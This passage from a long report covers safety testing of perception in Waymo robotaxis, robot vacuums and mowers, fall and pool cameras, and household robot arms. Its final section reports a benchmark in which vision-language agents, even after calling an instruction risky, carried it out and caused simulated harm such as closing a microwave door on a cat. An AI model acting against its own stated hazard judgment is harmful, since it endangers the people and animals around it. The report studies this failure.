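| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
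| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after another crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Its figures imply 3 such crashes, where the benchmark predicts about 58. Waymo's charts show 95 per cent confidence intervals. Calculated from these counts, with the benchmark treated as exact, the interval for the reduction is 85 to 99 per cent for serious crashes and 79 to 85 per cent for all injury crashes (183 against about 1,024). Results for single cities can be much less certain. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have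 had about a 15 per cent chance of having none.

Waymo raises the human benchmark for injury crashes because an estimated 32 per cent or so are never reported to the police. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent, instead of 82. Waymo acknowledges that the 32 per cent figure is a national estimate and may not fit the cities where it operates.

Empty cars are a more serious complication, because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed the crash reports that driverless-car operators must file with NHTSA and found that 52 per cent of the driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes, 28 per cent of those with a driverless car injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of those with a human driver. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised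 the first figure to 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. Empty cars can't explain the fall in pedestrian injuries, though, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82 per cent.

Critics can also object that Waymo is judging itself, although it uses crash reports that the law requires and publishes their identifiers so that others can repeat the analysis. Jang reports that researchers at IIHS did their own comparison and found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers had in the same areas and years. That reduction is smaller than Waymo's, but it is for a different and mostly milder set of crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study in which the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Property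 damage claims were 88 per cent lower than for human drivers overall, and injury claims were 92 per cent lower. Against newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, which answers most of the objection that Waymo compares new cars with old ones.

Operators still write the descriptions of their own crashes, and their wording can affect a study's results. Jang used a language model to identify from these descriptions which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car hit the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only 7. This matters more for studies that rely on the descriptions than for Waymo's comparison, which mostly uses the reports' fixed fields for injuries and airbags.

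Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars stay on pre-mapped urban roads and that catastrophic crashes are rare. At the national rate used by RAND, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few to compare death rates precisely. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, so it can't show whether Waymo is safer than human drivers there. However, the evidence of a large reduction in injuries is strong for the streets where Waymo operates.

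### What crash rates reveal about perception

Waymo's cars had seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, or one per 39 million miles. Even if perception errors caused all seven, the upper confidence bound on the rate of such crashes would be about one per 19 million miles. A system that often failed to detect people directly ahead could hardly have achieved this, so the record is good evidence that Waymo's perception works well in the situations its cars usually encounter.

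The crash rate counts only perception errors that end in a crash. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, the pedestrian may step back, or the car may already be slowing for a red light. The rate also combines data from many software versions, and a cautious planner can prevent crashes despite mediocre perception. To estimate the miss rate, engineers have to search the cars' recordings for late detections that did no harm.

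It is hard to find the cause of crashes from crash data. Rear-end crashes, for example, make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes and fell less than any other type in the table. Among the more severe ones, Jang found that driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind, while for human drivers the two were equally common. Inattentive drivers behind could explain this difference, but so could driverless cars braking for objects that aren't there. Jang found no sign of such braking in how often the cars were stationary when hit, but only the recordings from each car could show what it was braking for.

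An individual crash can be just as hard to interpret. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. Until they publish their findings, outsiders can't tell whether the car detected the child late or whether any driver could have stopped in time.

Crash rates don't include violations that don't end in a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus failures behind its December 2025 recall or the closed-lane incidents behind its November 2026 freeway recall, so crash statistics alone would not have revealed either problem.

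### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus and then passed it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software could treat a correctly stopped car as blocking the bus and make it drive on.

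This was a failure of prediction and decision-making. The car had detected the bus and responded to it, so testing whether perception could detect school buses would not have revealed the problem. The rule about priority vehicles already existed and became dangerous when engineers changed a different part of the software, so testing only the changed part is not enough.

Waymo corrected the software on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It believed its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said the problem was resolved.

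At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistance agent whether the bus had active signals. The agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB has not explained why the car needed to ask. If the car couldn't identify the lights, perception may also have contributed. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which suggests that performing better than human drivers is a low standard here.

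In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the recall remedy, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district documented 19 school bus safety violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved while a student was crossing. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more. NHTSA wants to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Until it does, nobody outside Waymo and the agency can say how many were perception failures.

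The correction may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. The fault had been widespread for only about nine weeks before Waymo fixed it, and the fleet drove for months afterwards. If there had been 12 incidents in those nine weeks and 13 in the next 30 school weeks, most would have come after the correction even though the weekly rate had fallen by two-thirds. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the actual rates can't be compared because the total is confidential. But the continued incidents do show that the correction didn't solve the whole problem.

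Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because schools close for the summer and a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a ticket. Waymo's first known incident, in September 2025, didn't lead to a citation.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway failures recurred after a recall meant to correct them. The earlier events in the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the autumn incidents come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

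| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and resumes freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
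| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

For the Phoenix incidents, Waymo told NHTSA that its cars "did not recognize" the closure signs, which points to perception. For the Bay Area incidents, it said the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the roadworks. Those explanations need different fixes, and the filing doesn't give the number of cars each applies to. Waymo's June update addressed both by improving recognition, giving roadworks higher priority and slowing cars that might be in roadworks.

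Waymo has not publicly established which of the two failed in the autumn. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company says only that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving. A car could do that because it didn't detect the cones, detected them but didn't infer that the lane was closed, or judged another lane to be more dangerous. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

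California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless freeway operations, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited an incident in which three cars entered an active closure on Route 101, and it linked the ban to the failure of corrections made after May, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports. It also cited a car on Interstate 280 that tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. There is no public information on whether the car had recognised them as police.

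Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that, to get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo called the events largely isolated and said it was working with the state to resume. It has stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide and returned to freeway testing with specialists at the wheel. As of late November, the recall had no final remedy.

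### A hidden officer and a flooded road

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over how its cars respond to police officers who direct traffic by hand. One of its cars had followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of him and the car was in a collision. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November. The car had evidently perceived the officer at first, but it may then have lost track of him, or kept track of him and wrongly decided that his instruction no longer applied. The public account fits both explanations. An engineer would need to know which is correct, because only the first problem requires better tracking of people who are out of sight.

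The flood recall is easier to classify. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) therefore describes a failure of decision-making, although a better estimate of the depth might also have helped. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD for 3,791 vehicles, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This protects passengers immediately, but only where Waymo can predict the flooding.

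### Checking that a fix worked

Engineers should begin by reproducing the failure with the old software. If the old version passes the test, a pass by the new version doesn't show that the failure was fixed. They can reproduce a perception failure by replaying the raw sensor data, but a decision-making failure usually needs a closed-loop simulation. In the school-bus case, the test has to include the moment when the stopped car decides it is blocking the bus.

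They then vary the scene. The bus might stand on the far side of a wider road, a van might hide its stop arm, or a child might cross late. They should also include buses with their lights off, because otherwise a car that stops for every bus would pass. It helps to withhold some field incidents from the people who write the correction. If they work from eight of the closed-lane incidents, the other three can serve as a fairer test, provided those three happened at different closures from the eight.

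The correction may also cause new errors. Waymo's school-bus remedy gave staying put for a stopped bus priority over getting out of the way, so testers should check that its cars still make way for ambulances. They can run the old and new versions on a large set of unused recordings to see which encounters each one fails. If the new version corrects 50 failures and introduces 40, the total falls by 10, but testers still need to examine the 40 new failures in case they are more dangerous than the 50 it corrected.

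After release, the developer has to track how often failures happen. Suppose a failure used to happen 10 times per 10 million miles, and the developer claims that a correction has reduced this to once per 10 million miles. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30 million miles without that failure. Because the test allows no failures, the correction is likely to pass only if the true rate is well below the claimed one.

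A developer needs much less driving to show that the rate has fallen at all. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the 10 million miles before the correction and 1 in the 10 million after it. If the correction had done nothing, each of the 11 incidents would be equally likely to fall in either period, and the chance of at most one falling in the second would be 12 in 2,048, or about 0.6 per cent. The developer could therefore be confident that the rate had fallen, but not that it had fallen tenfold.

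This comparison can make a correction look more effective than it was, because developers usually act after an unusually bad period. If the long-term rate was 5 and chance produced 10, the count would probably have fallen without the correction. Incidents also cluster, because cars running the same software can all make the same mistake at one closure. The 13 freeway incidents in the spring happened on only three dates, so they are closer to three independent events than to 13. The drop to zero in the summer is therefore weaker evidence that the June update worked than the raw counts suggest.

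Waymo's fleet covered roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it could drive 30 million in about two months. But few of those miles involve a stopped school bus, and almost none do in July, so encounters are a better unit than miles. If a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, 30 million miles contain 3,000 encounters, and the claimed rate amounts to one failure in 1,000. The developer can stage many suitably varied encounters on a test track, and can count the real ones from the cars' recordings without waiting for a citation.

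While Waymo keeps its driverless cars off freeways, it can't do this kind of check, because the cars will have no closed-lane incidents there whether or not the software has improved. The evidence for letting them back has to come from simulations, staged closures and supervised driving. The June update shows that whatever testing Waymo did before resuming freeway trips was not enough.

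## Testing robot vacuums, mowers and home cameras

Makers of home devices have much less field evidence than Waymo. Owners rarely report it when a vacuum drives off the top stair or a camera misses a fall, and no public database of these incidents is comparable to the crash reports that operators of driverless cars must file. For example, hedgehog rescue centres suspected that robotic mowers were causing more of the cuts they treated, but *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2021) found that nobody had counted the cases rigorously.

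Home devices also have cheaper sensors and slower processors than cars, and no trained operator watches them. Toddlers crawl at the height of the sensors, and pets sleep on the floor. A glass door or a black rug can cause a failure that recurs in one home and never happens in another, so testers should count homes as well as encounters. If a vacuum has no such failure in 100 randomly chosen homes, then by the rule of three up to 3 per cent of homes could still have one, or 30,000 of a million customers.

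Low speed and low force make up for some of this. A 4-kilogram vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second has about as much energy as a bag of sugar dropped from 2 centimetres, so failing to detect a chair leg does no harm. The table shows when low speed and force are no longer enough to prevent harm.

| Device | What can make a miss harmless | When it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Low speed and force; a bumper that stops the wheels | Stairs, cables and pet waste |
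| Mower | A bumper; a sensor that stops the blades when the body lifts; blades that fold away | The blades reach an animal before they stop |
| Fall or pool camera | Nothing in the camera | Nobody else is watching |

### Cables, stairs and pet waste

Many robot vacuums map a home with a small lidar on top. It scans a horizontal plane above the vacuum's body, so it finds walls and table legs but misses cables and socks. To recognise low objects, the vacuum needs a camera or depth sensor at the front and usually a trained detector.

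A robot vacuum can detect stairs without a trained model. Infrared sensors under its front edge shine light at the floor, and the vacuum stops when too little reflects back. With the braking assumed earlier for a home robot, a vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second needs 4.5 centimetres to stop. If the sensor is 5 centimetres ahead of the wheels, the vacuum has less than 0.02 seconds to detect the edge and start braking. Slowing to 0.2 metres per second near an edge would allow 0.15 seconds.

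A black rug also reflects little infrared light, so the vacuum may register it as a drop and not cross it. An owner who tapes over the sensors to get the rug cleaned also removes the protection against falling down stairs. Testers should include dark rugs, dusty sensors and direct sunlight, and the tests are quick enough to repeat many times. If a vacuum approaches the stairs ten times a day and the limit is one fall in ten years, showing with 95 per cent confidence that it meets the limit takes about 110,000 approaches without a fall. A test rig that ran one approach every ten seconds would finish in about 13 days.

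Cables are harder to detect because they may be only a few pixels wide and the same colour as the carpet. The harm depends on what the cable is attached to. A phone charger's cable jams the brush, but even a gentle pull on the cord of a kettle or lamp could bring the appliance down on a child. A useful test varies the floor and the cable's thickness, colour and shape, and records whether the brush catches the cable.

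A bumper is useless for avoiding pet waste because contact does the damage. A false detection only leaves a patch of floor dirty, so the maker can make the detector far more sensitive than a car's. Showing a miss rate of at most 1 per cent takes about 300 encounters without a miss. Testers can use replicas for most of these, but they also need some real examples to check that the detector responds the same way to both. When iRobot launched its Roomba j7+ in 2021, it promised to replace any unit that failed to avoid solid pet waste. The promise gave iRobot a reason to keep misses rare, but buyers couldn't work out the miss rate from it.

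### Mowers and hedgehogs

A robotic mower is also slow, but its blades can injure an animal that its body would only nudge. In 2020 Rasmussen and colleagues tested 18 mower models on hedgehogs that had died at rescue centres. They used four weight classes and three positions, for 216 tests in all. None of the mowers, including those with cameras or ultrasonic sensors, detected a hedgehog without touching it.

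None of the mowers detected hedgehogs under 200 grams. Some passed over these without visible damage because the animals were lower than the blades. With larger hedgehogs, many mowers nudged the animal and turned away. Others drove onto the carcass, which sometimes lifted the front of the mower and stopped the blades in time. When the blades did not stop in time, the injuries ranged from small punctures to a partial decapitation. If the blades are 20 centimetres behind the front edge of a mower moving at 0.38 metres per second, they reach the hedgehog about half a second after first contact, which leaves little time to stop them.

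In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (2023), Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues tested 19 models, including some from the earlier study, with hedgehog carcasses in six positions. One mower turned away without touching the carcass, but drove onto it when the researchers repeated the test. They suspect that it had first reacted to something in the background, such as their camera. Seven models had ultrasonic sensors or radar, but none had a camera, so the results can't show how well current mowers with cameras detect hedgehogs.

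The two studies had different results on whether a mower's design affects the damage it does. In the first, mowers with pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something hard, did significantly less damage than those with fixed blades. Skid plates and front-wheel drive also seemed to help. In the second, no design feature had a clear effect. The first analysis made its evidence look stronger than it was by treating all tests as independent, although each model was tested 12 times. But only two of the 19 models in the second study had fixed blades, so it could easily have missed a real benefit of pivoting ones.

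The hedgehog's height had a greater effect on the risk of injury. The risk was highest at about 7 centimetres, the height of a young hedgehog that has just left its mother, and was lower for taller animals.

In *Facing Danger*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) drove a mower without blades toward 50 live hedgehogs, twice each, to see how they would react. In 43 of the 100 encounters, the hedgehog stayed as the handler had placed it, upright with its snout tucked in. It ran away in 15 and curled up in one. Staff stopped the mower half a metre away, or a metre away for the first ten animals, so the experiment doesn't show what hedgehogs do at the last moment. But it suggests that a mower's safety can't depend on hedgehogs moving out of the way.

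The researchers used these results to propose a standard test with two sizes of dummy. The mower drives at each dummy 60 times, 20 times in each of three positions. It earns a "safe for hedgehogs" label only if it never does more than nudge or flip the dummy. Sixty runs without an injury are fairly weak evidence of safety, because a mower that injured small hedgehogs in one encounter out of 50 would still pass all 60 runs with the small dummy about 30 per cent of the time.

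The test measures only harm, not how the mower avoids it, so it suits mowers that rely on touch better than those that use cameras. The planned dummy has no head and looks the same from the front and back, because it is meant to behave like a carcass in a collision. A detector trained on real hedgehogs might not recognise it, and a manufacturer could train a detector to recognise the dummy and little else. The carcass tests also took place in daylight, but hedgehogs are active at night. A mower with a camera would need further tests in the dark, perhaps starting with recordings of live hedgehogs. For now, the researchers advise owners to mow only by day and to check the lawn first.

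### Nine false alarms a day

If a fall-detection camera misses a fall, it has no physical backup like a robot vacuum's bumper. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (Junca and Junca, 2026) cites a study of people over 90 in which about 80 per cent of those who fell were unable to get up by themselves at least once. Three in ten of that group lay on the floor for an hour or more.

A fall-detection camera films ordinary activity nearly all the time, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. If it classifies each ten-second window separately, it makes 8,640 classifications a day, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent produces about nine false alarms daily. If the resident falls once in 100 days and the camera detects the fall, there will be one real alarm and about 864 false ones.

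Limiting false alarms to one a month requires a rate of about 1 in 260,000 windows. By the rule of three, showing this takes three months of recording without a false alarm. The result applies only to that home, since another resident might exercise on the floor every morning, which could trigger more false alarms.

The camera has fewer clips to judge if a simple program first picks out moments with sudden noise or movement. In Junca and Junca's system, such a program selected about 125 clips per day of ordinary life. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per clip, that would mean one false alarm every eight days. But a quiet, slow collapse in a busy room doesn't trigger the program, and Junca and Junca did not measure how many falls the program misses.

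When a home system detects a fall, it can first ask aloud whether the resident is okay, which is much less disruptive than sending an ambulance. But a household will probably still switch off a device that interrupts it twice a day.

### Staged falls and real ones

Junca and Junca compared three ways of detecting falls in low-resolution thermal video, which shows body heat but no faces. The laboratory falls came from a public dataset of six adults staging falls. The home recordings covered 76 hours of ordinary life in one room, plus nine falls the researchers staged in view of the camera. Both researchers work for Senecta, which makes the device.

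| Method | Laboratory falls caught | Home falls caught | False alarms per day at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the laboratory data | 100% | 6 of 9 | 14.2 |
| Hand-written rule about sudden descent | 94% | 7 of 9 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, full instructions | 69% | 4 of 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, one sentence removed | 83% | 9 of 9 | 0 in a small sample |

The first two methods did very well in the laboratory, raising false alarms on only 1.1 per cent of clips without falls, but at home they would raise too many to tolerate. Gemini, Google's general model for text, images and video, was not trained on the thermal dataset and detected fewer of the laboratory falls, but it raised no false alarms in 395 home clips. That result is still consistent with up to 1.2 false alarms a day.

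The difference came from one sentence in the prompt, which told Gemini that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. The researchers had added it because an earlier version inferred falls behind the bed from a downward movement and a thud, but Gemini also applied it to people lying at the edge of the picture. Without the sentence, Gemini caught all nine visible falls but also classified both deliberate lie-downs as falls. It raised no false alarms in 73 clips of ordinary life, but that is too few clips to rule out a rate of about six false alarms a day. A developer who changes such a sentence should repeat the tests, just as after changing a detector's threshold.

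The version with the full instructions also raised no alarm in any of the 22 clips that began with someone already on the floor after a fall, so if it misses a fall, it may not raise an alarm afterwards while the person is still on the floor.

Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025), in *OmniFall*, measured how well models trained on staged falls detect real ones. They trained a video model on one staged dataset at a time, then tested it on that dataset and on videos of genuine accidents. The model trained on the largest dataset, with 50 actors, detected 91 per cent of staged falls but only 51 per cent of accidental ones. Its ability to recognise a person lying on the ground after a fall dropped from 92 to 10 per cent. Actors usually get up at once, so staged recordings contain few examples of people who can't. Combining eight staged datasets improved the results on real accidents, but they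 remained well below those on staged falls.

The accident videos are also a substitute for what a fall camera would see. They come from a collection of filmed mishaps, many of them outdoors. Schneider and colleagues chose clips in which the fall was clearly visible, and they consider it ethically impractical to collect real falls of older people. Junca and Junca cite one small test of 13 published algorithms for worn motion sensors that used 29 real falls. The algorithms detected an average of 57 per cent of the falls and raised 3 to 85 false alarms a day. Success with staged falls is therefore a minimum requirement for a fall detector, but a poor estimate of how many real falls it will detect.

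### Drowning detection in pools

Unlike fall cameras, safety cameras in public pools have a published standard with a pass mark. ISO's *Public swimming pools* (ISO 20380, 2017) covers cameras that detect a motionless body on the bottom. The system must raise the alarm at a fixed time, no more than 15 seconds after the body comes to rest. It must detect at least 80 per cent of test placements and raise no more than five false alarms a day per pool, averaged over 30 days. ISO reviewed the standard in 2023 and kept it in force.

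The *DDS Research Project* (2021), by the British leisure-industry body ukactive, tested four drowning detection systems, each in a different pool. Testers lowered a dummy to the bottom at many positions and timed how long the alarm took to sound. They then ran a shorter version with at least ten swimmers in the water, which the standard does not require.

| Condition | Within 2 s of the set time | Within 15 s | Within 30 s | Worst pool, within 30 s |
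|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty pool, 192 placements | 46% | 70% | 84% | 62% |
| With swimmers, 96 placements | 36% | 41% | 82% | 46% |

The two-second margin makes the systems look worse than they were, because it counts early alarms as failures. Early alarms were the main reason for the low score in the empty pool, and a lifeguard probably wouldn't object to them. The delay with swimmers in the pool is more worrying, because the systems eventually detected nearly as many dummies as in the empty pool, but far fewer within 15 seconds. The systems also detected only 9 of 16 dummies placed in corners, an area the standard test leaves out. The tests date from late 2019, and ukactive notes that manufacturers have since changed their hardware and software.

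A dummy on the bottom of a pool represents only the final stage of a drowning. ISO 20380 warns that such systems can't detect every accident, including people floating at or just below the surface. A draft of a second standard, ISO's *Public Swimming Pools* (2026), adds tests for people who struggle, sink quietly or float face down. A system would have to detect 80 per cent of all test cases and 60 per cent of each type, so it could miss two in five of the face-down tests and still pass. The draft would also allow 15 false alarms a day.

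Nobody knows how well either test predicts rescues. ukactive found that pools had no standard way to report incidents and that many success stories came from manufacturers. In ukactive's *Drowning Detection System Research Project* (2021), lifeguards complained that false alarms distracted them and made them trust the system less. A lifeguard can check an alarm by looking at the water, so five false alarms a day may be tolerable at a pool but not in a bedroom. ukactive's *Swimming Pool Supervision Technology Guidance (Automated Detection)* (2026) treats the technology as support for lifeguards, never as a replacement. A garden pool usually has no lifeguard, and ISO 20380 excludes domestic pools and any pool smaller than 150 square metres. Passing its test would therefore be weak evidence that a camera sold for home use works.

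### The homes missing from the data

Vacuum makers need permission to record inside homes, unlike robotaxi companies, which can record on public streets. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that images from development versions of a Roomba, including one of a woman on a toilet, had reached social media through workers hired to label them. iRobot said that the people in the images had agreed to be recorded. Leaks like this give other people a good reason to refuse permission.

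Refusals leave gaps in the test data. Volunteers may have tidier homes than other customers, and they may switch the device off when children are undressed or someone is ill. The recordings could then cover every type of floor but miss the situations in which a fall or a collision is most likely. Privacy also limits outside checks. Junca and Junca published Gemini's answers for the laboratory clips but kept the home recordings private, so other researchers can't re-examine the false-alarm results.

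Less detailed sensors protect privacy but make falls harder to detect. When Junca and Junca reduced the laboratory video from 32 by 24 pixels to 8 by 6, the share of falls that Gemini detected dropped from 69 to 34 per cent. Schneider and colleagues instead generated 12,000 artificial videos with people of many ages in varied surroundings. Models trained on them were better at recognising someone who remained on the ground. But artificial videos can't show how often a real household will set off a false alarm, so makers still need long recordings from homes. Processing the video on the device and storing only the number of alarms would help protect privacy, but someone would still have to find out which alarms were false and which falls the device missed.

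### What the product rules ask

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and changes to the AI Act's timetable do not delay it, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). The regulation covers robotic mowers but exempts household appliances already covered by EU low-voltage or radio-equipment rules, which should include a robot vacuum with Wi-Fi. A fall-detection camera isn't machinery because it has no moving parts. It must meet radio-equipment and general product-safety rules, and also medical-device rules if the maker sells it for a medical purpose. None of these laws sets a maximum miss rate for perception.

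The Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess some learned components. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need this assessment, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. A camera that stops a mower's blades when it sees a child performs a safety function, but one that only steers around toys, while the bumper and lift sensor protect people, arguably does not.

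Intertek (2025), a company that tests products for manufacturers, points out that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear how many products this category includes. The term could cover only models that keep learning after sale, or also the far more common models that stop learning before release. Under the narrow reading, a mower with a fixed detector could avoid compulsory outside assessment even if that detector were all that protected a child. The wider reading is safer for the public, because a fixed model can also miss children, but it might encourage manufacturers to leave cameras out of the safety system. Mowers would then rely on bumpers and lift sensors, which the carcass tests show often fail to protect small animals.

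Hedgehogs may not benefit under either reading. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/1230* reproduces the regulation's aim of protecting people and, "where appropriate, domestic animals and property", along with the environment where applicable. This clearly covers a dog on the lawn, but a wild hedgehog would have to count as part of the environment. A specific test such as the proposed one would protect hedgehogs more reliably.

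## Testing household robots controlled by general vision models

A robot vacuum does one job, so its maker can list most of the things it has to avoid. People will ask a household robot with arms to do hundreds of jobs, and the same movement can be harmless or dangerous depending on what else is in the room. Closing a microwave is safe unless a cat is in the door's path. Testers therefore have to check whether the robot recognises what its actions would do, as well as the objects around it.

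### Two ways to control an arm

A vision-language model (VLM) agent is a general model, like those behind chatbots, that looks at camera images and issues motion commands. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of them on a simulated robot arm. In each round, the agent receives an image of the table, another from a camera on the robot's wrist, the gripper's position and the results of its last actions. It replies with up to three commands, such as "pick" with a point in the image, and ordinary software moves the arm there. The agent can also refuse the instruction or report that it has finished.

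A vision-language-action (VLA) model, like those for driving, outputs the movements directly. Most VLA models learn by copying demonstrations, as Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*. Training adjusts the model to minimise

−Σ log *π*(*aₜ* | *o*₁…*oₜ*, *l*),

where *l* is the instruction, *o*₁…*oₜ* are the observations so far, *aₜ* is what the demonstrator did next, and *π* is the probability that the model gives to that action. The sum gets smaller as the model imitates the demonstrator more closely. If no demonstrator ever declines an instruction, the model has no example of declining to copy.

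Neither kind of model has to produce a list of objects, so testers face the same difficulty as with end-to-end driving models. Even if there were a list, checking it would only test whether the robot can identify objects such as the cat. To avoid hitting the cat with the microwave door, the robot must also work out where the door will swing, recognize that the cat is in that space and leave the door open. When Chang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra whether closing the microwave would be risky, it answered yes. When the model controlled the arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat, but it closed the door and hit the cat.

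### What LBJ-Bench found

Chang and colleagues built LBJ-Bench, a benchmark of 91 hazardous and 12 safe household scenes. They collected 57 candidate hazards from British housing guidance, an international guide to child safety and insurance surveys, and kept the 17 that a robot arm could cause and the simulator could represent. The hazards involve fire, burns, collisions, electricity, poisoning and damage to property. None of the hazardous tasks can be finished safely, so the right response is not to do them.

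Chang and colleagues used the simulator's record of positions and contacts to determine whether harm occurred, for example whether a tissue box came to rest on a lit burner. To check this rule, they ran the scenes with an idle robot, and none counted as harmful. When they forced each requested outcome, all 91 hazardous scenes counted as harmful. Three people also watched 100 recorded episodes, and their majority verdict matched the simulator-based result in 98.

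Each agent then received three reworded instructions for each hazardous scene. In a separate test, the agent saw the same image and instruction and only had to say whether following the instruction would be a safety risk. The table gives results for six of the twelve agents.

| Agent | Hazardous instructions called risky | Refused as unsafe | Failed | Caused harm | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
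| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 4.0% | 23.8% | 91.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 1.8% | 26.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 4.0% | 39.2% | 86.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 23.8% | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 22.0% | 69.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 93.8% | 2.9% | 8.3% |

Ten of the twelve agents called more than 87 per cent of the hazardous instructions risky. Across all twelve agents, when they controlled the arm, they refused in 27.3 per cent of hazardous episodes, failed in 35.3 per cent and caused harm in 37.4 per cent.

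The first column probably overstates how well the models recognise hazards. Chang and colleagues asked the question only about hazardous scenes, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100 per cent. The question also prompts the model to look for a risk, which an ordinary instruction does not. Still, GPT-6 Luna's drop from 95.6 per cent to 12.8 per cent is too large to dismiss, and a developer who had only asked the question would not have discovered it.

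Agents caused harm in 49.7 per cent of episodes in which only the image showed the hazard, as with "turn on the stove", compared with 25.2 per cent of those in which the original instruction stated it. Disguising the request made much less difference. The harm rate was 37.5 per cent with the original wording and between 34.9 and 40.5 per cent with the three rewordings.

The overall harm rate also depends on the mix of hazards. In 25 of the 91 scenes, the task is to put a closed medicine bottle or a cleaning product next to food or within reach of a baby or kitten. Agents did so in 61.1 per cent of these episodes. Without these scenes, the harm rate falls to about 28 per cent for all twelve agents and to about 8 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. A closed bottle beside a plate is a less urgent danger than a hot pan on a baby, so developers should set a separate limit for each kind of hazard, as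 they should for each kind of car crash.

### Why the agents caused harm

After choosing its actions, each agent wrote a short note about them. Chang and colleagues had a language model use these notes to sort the 1,224 harmful episodes, and human annotators agreed with the model on 98 of 100 samples.

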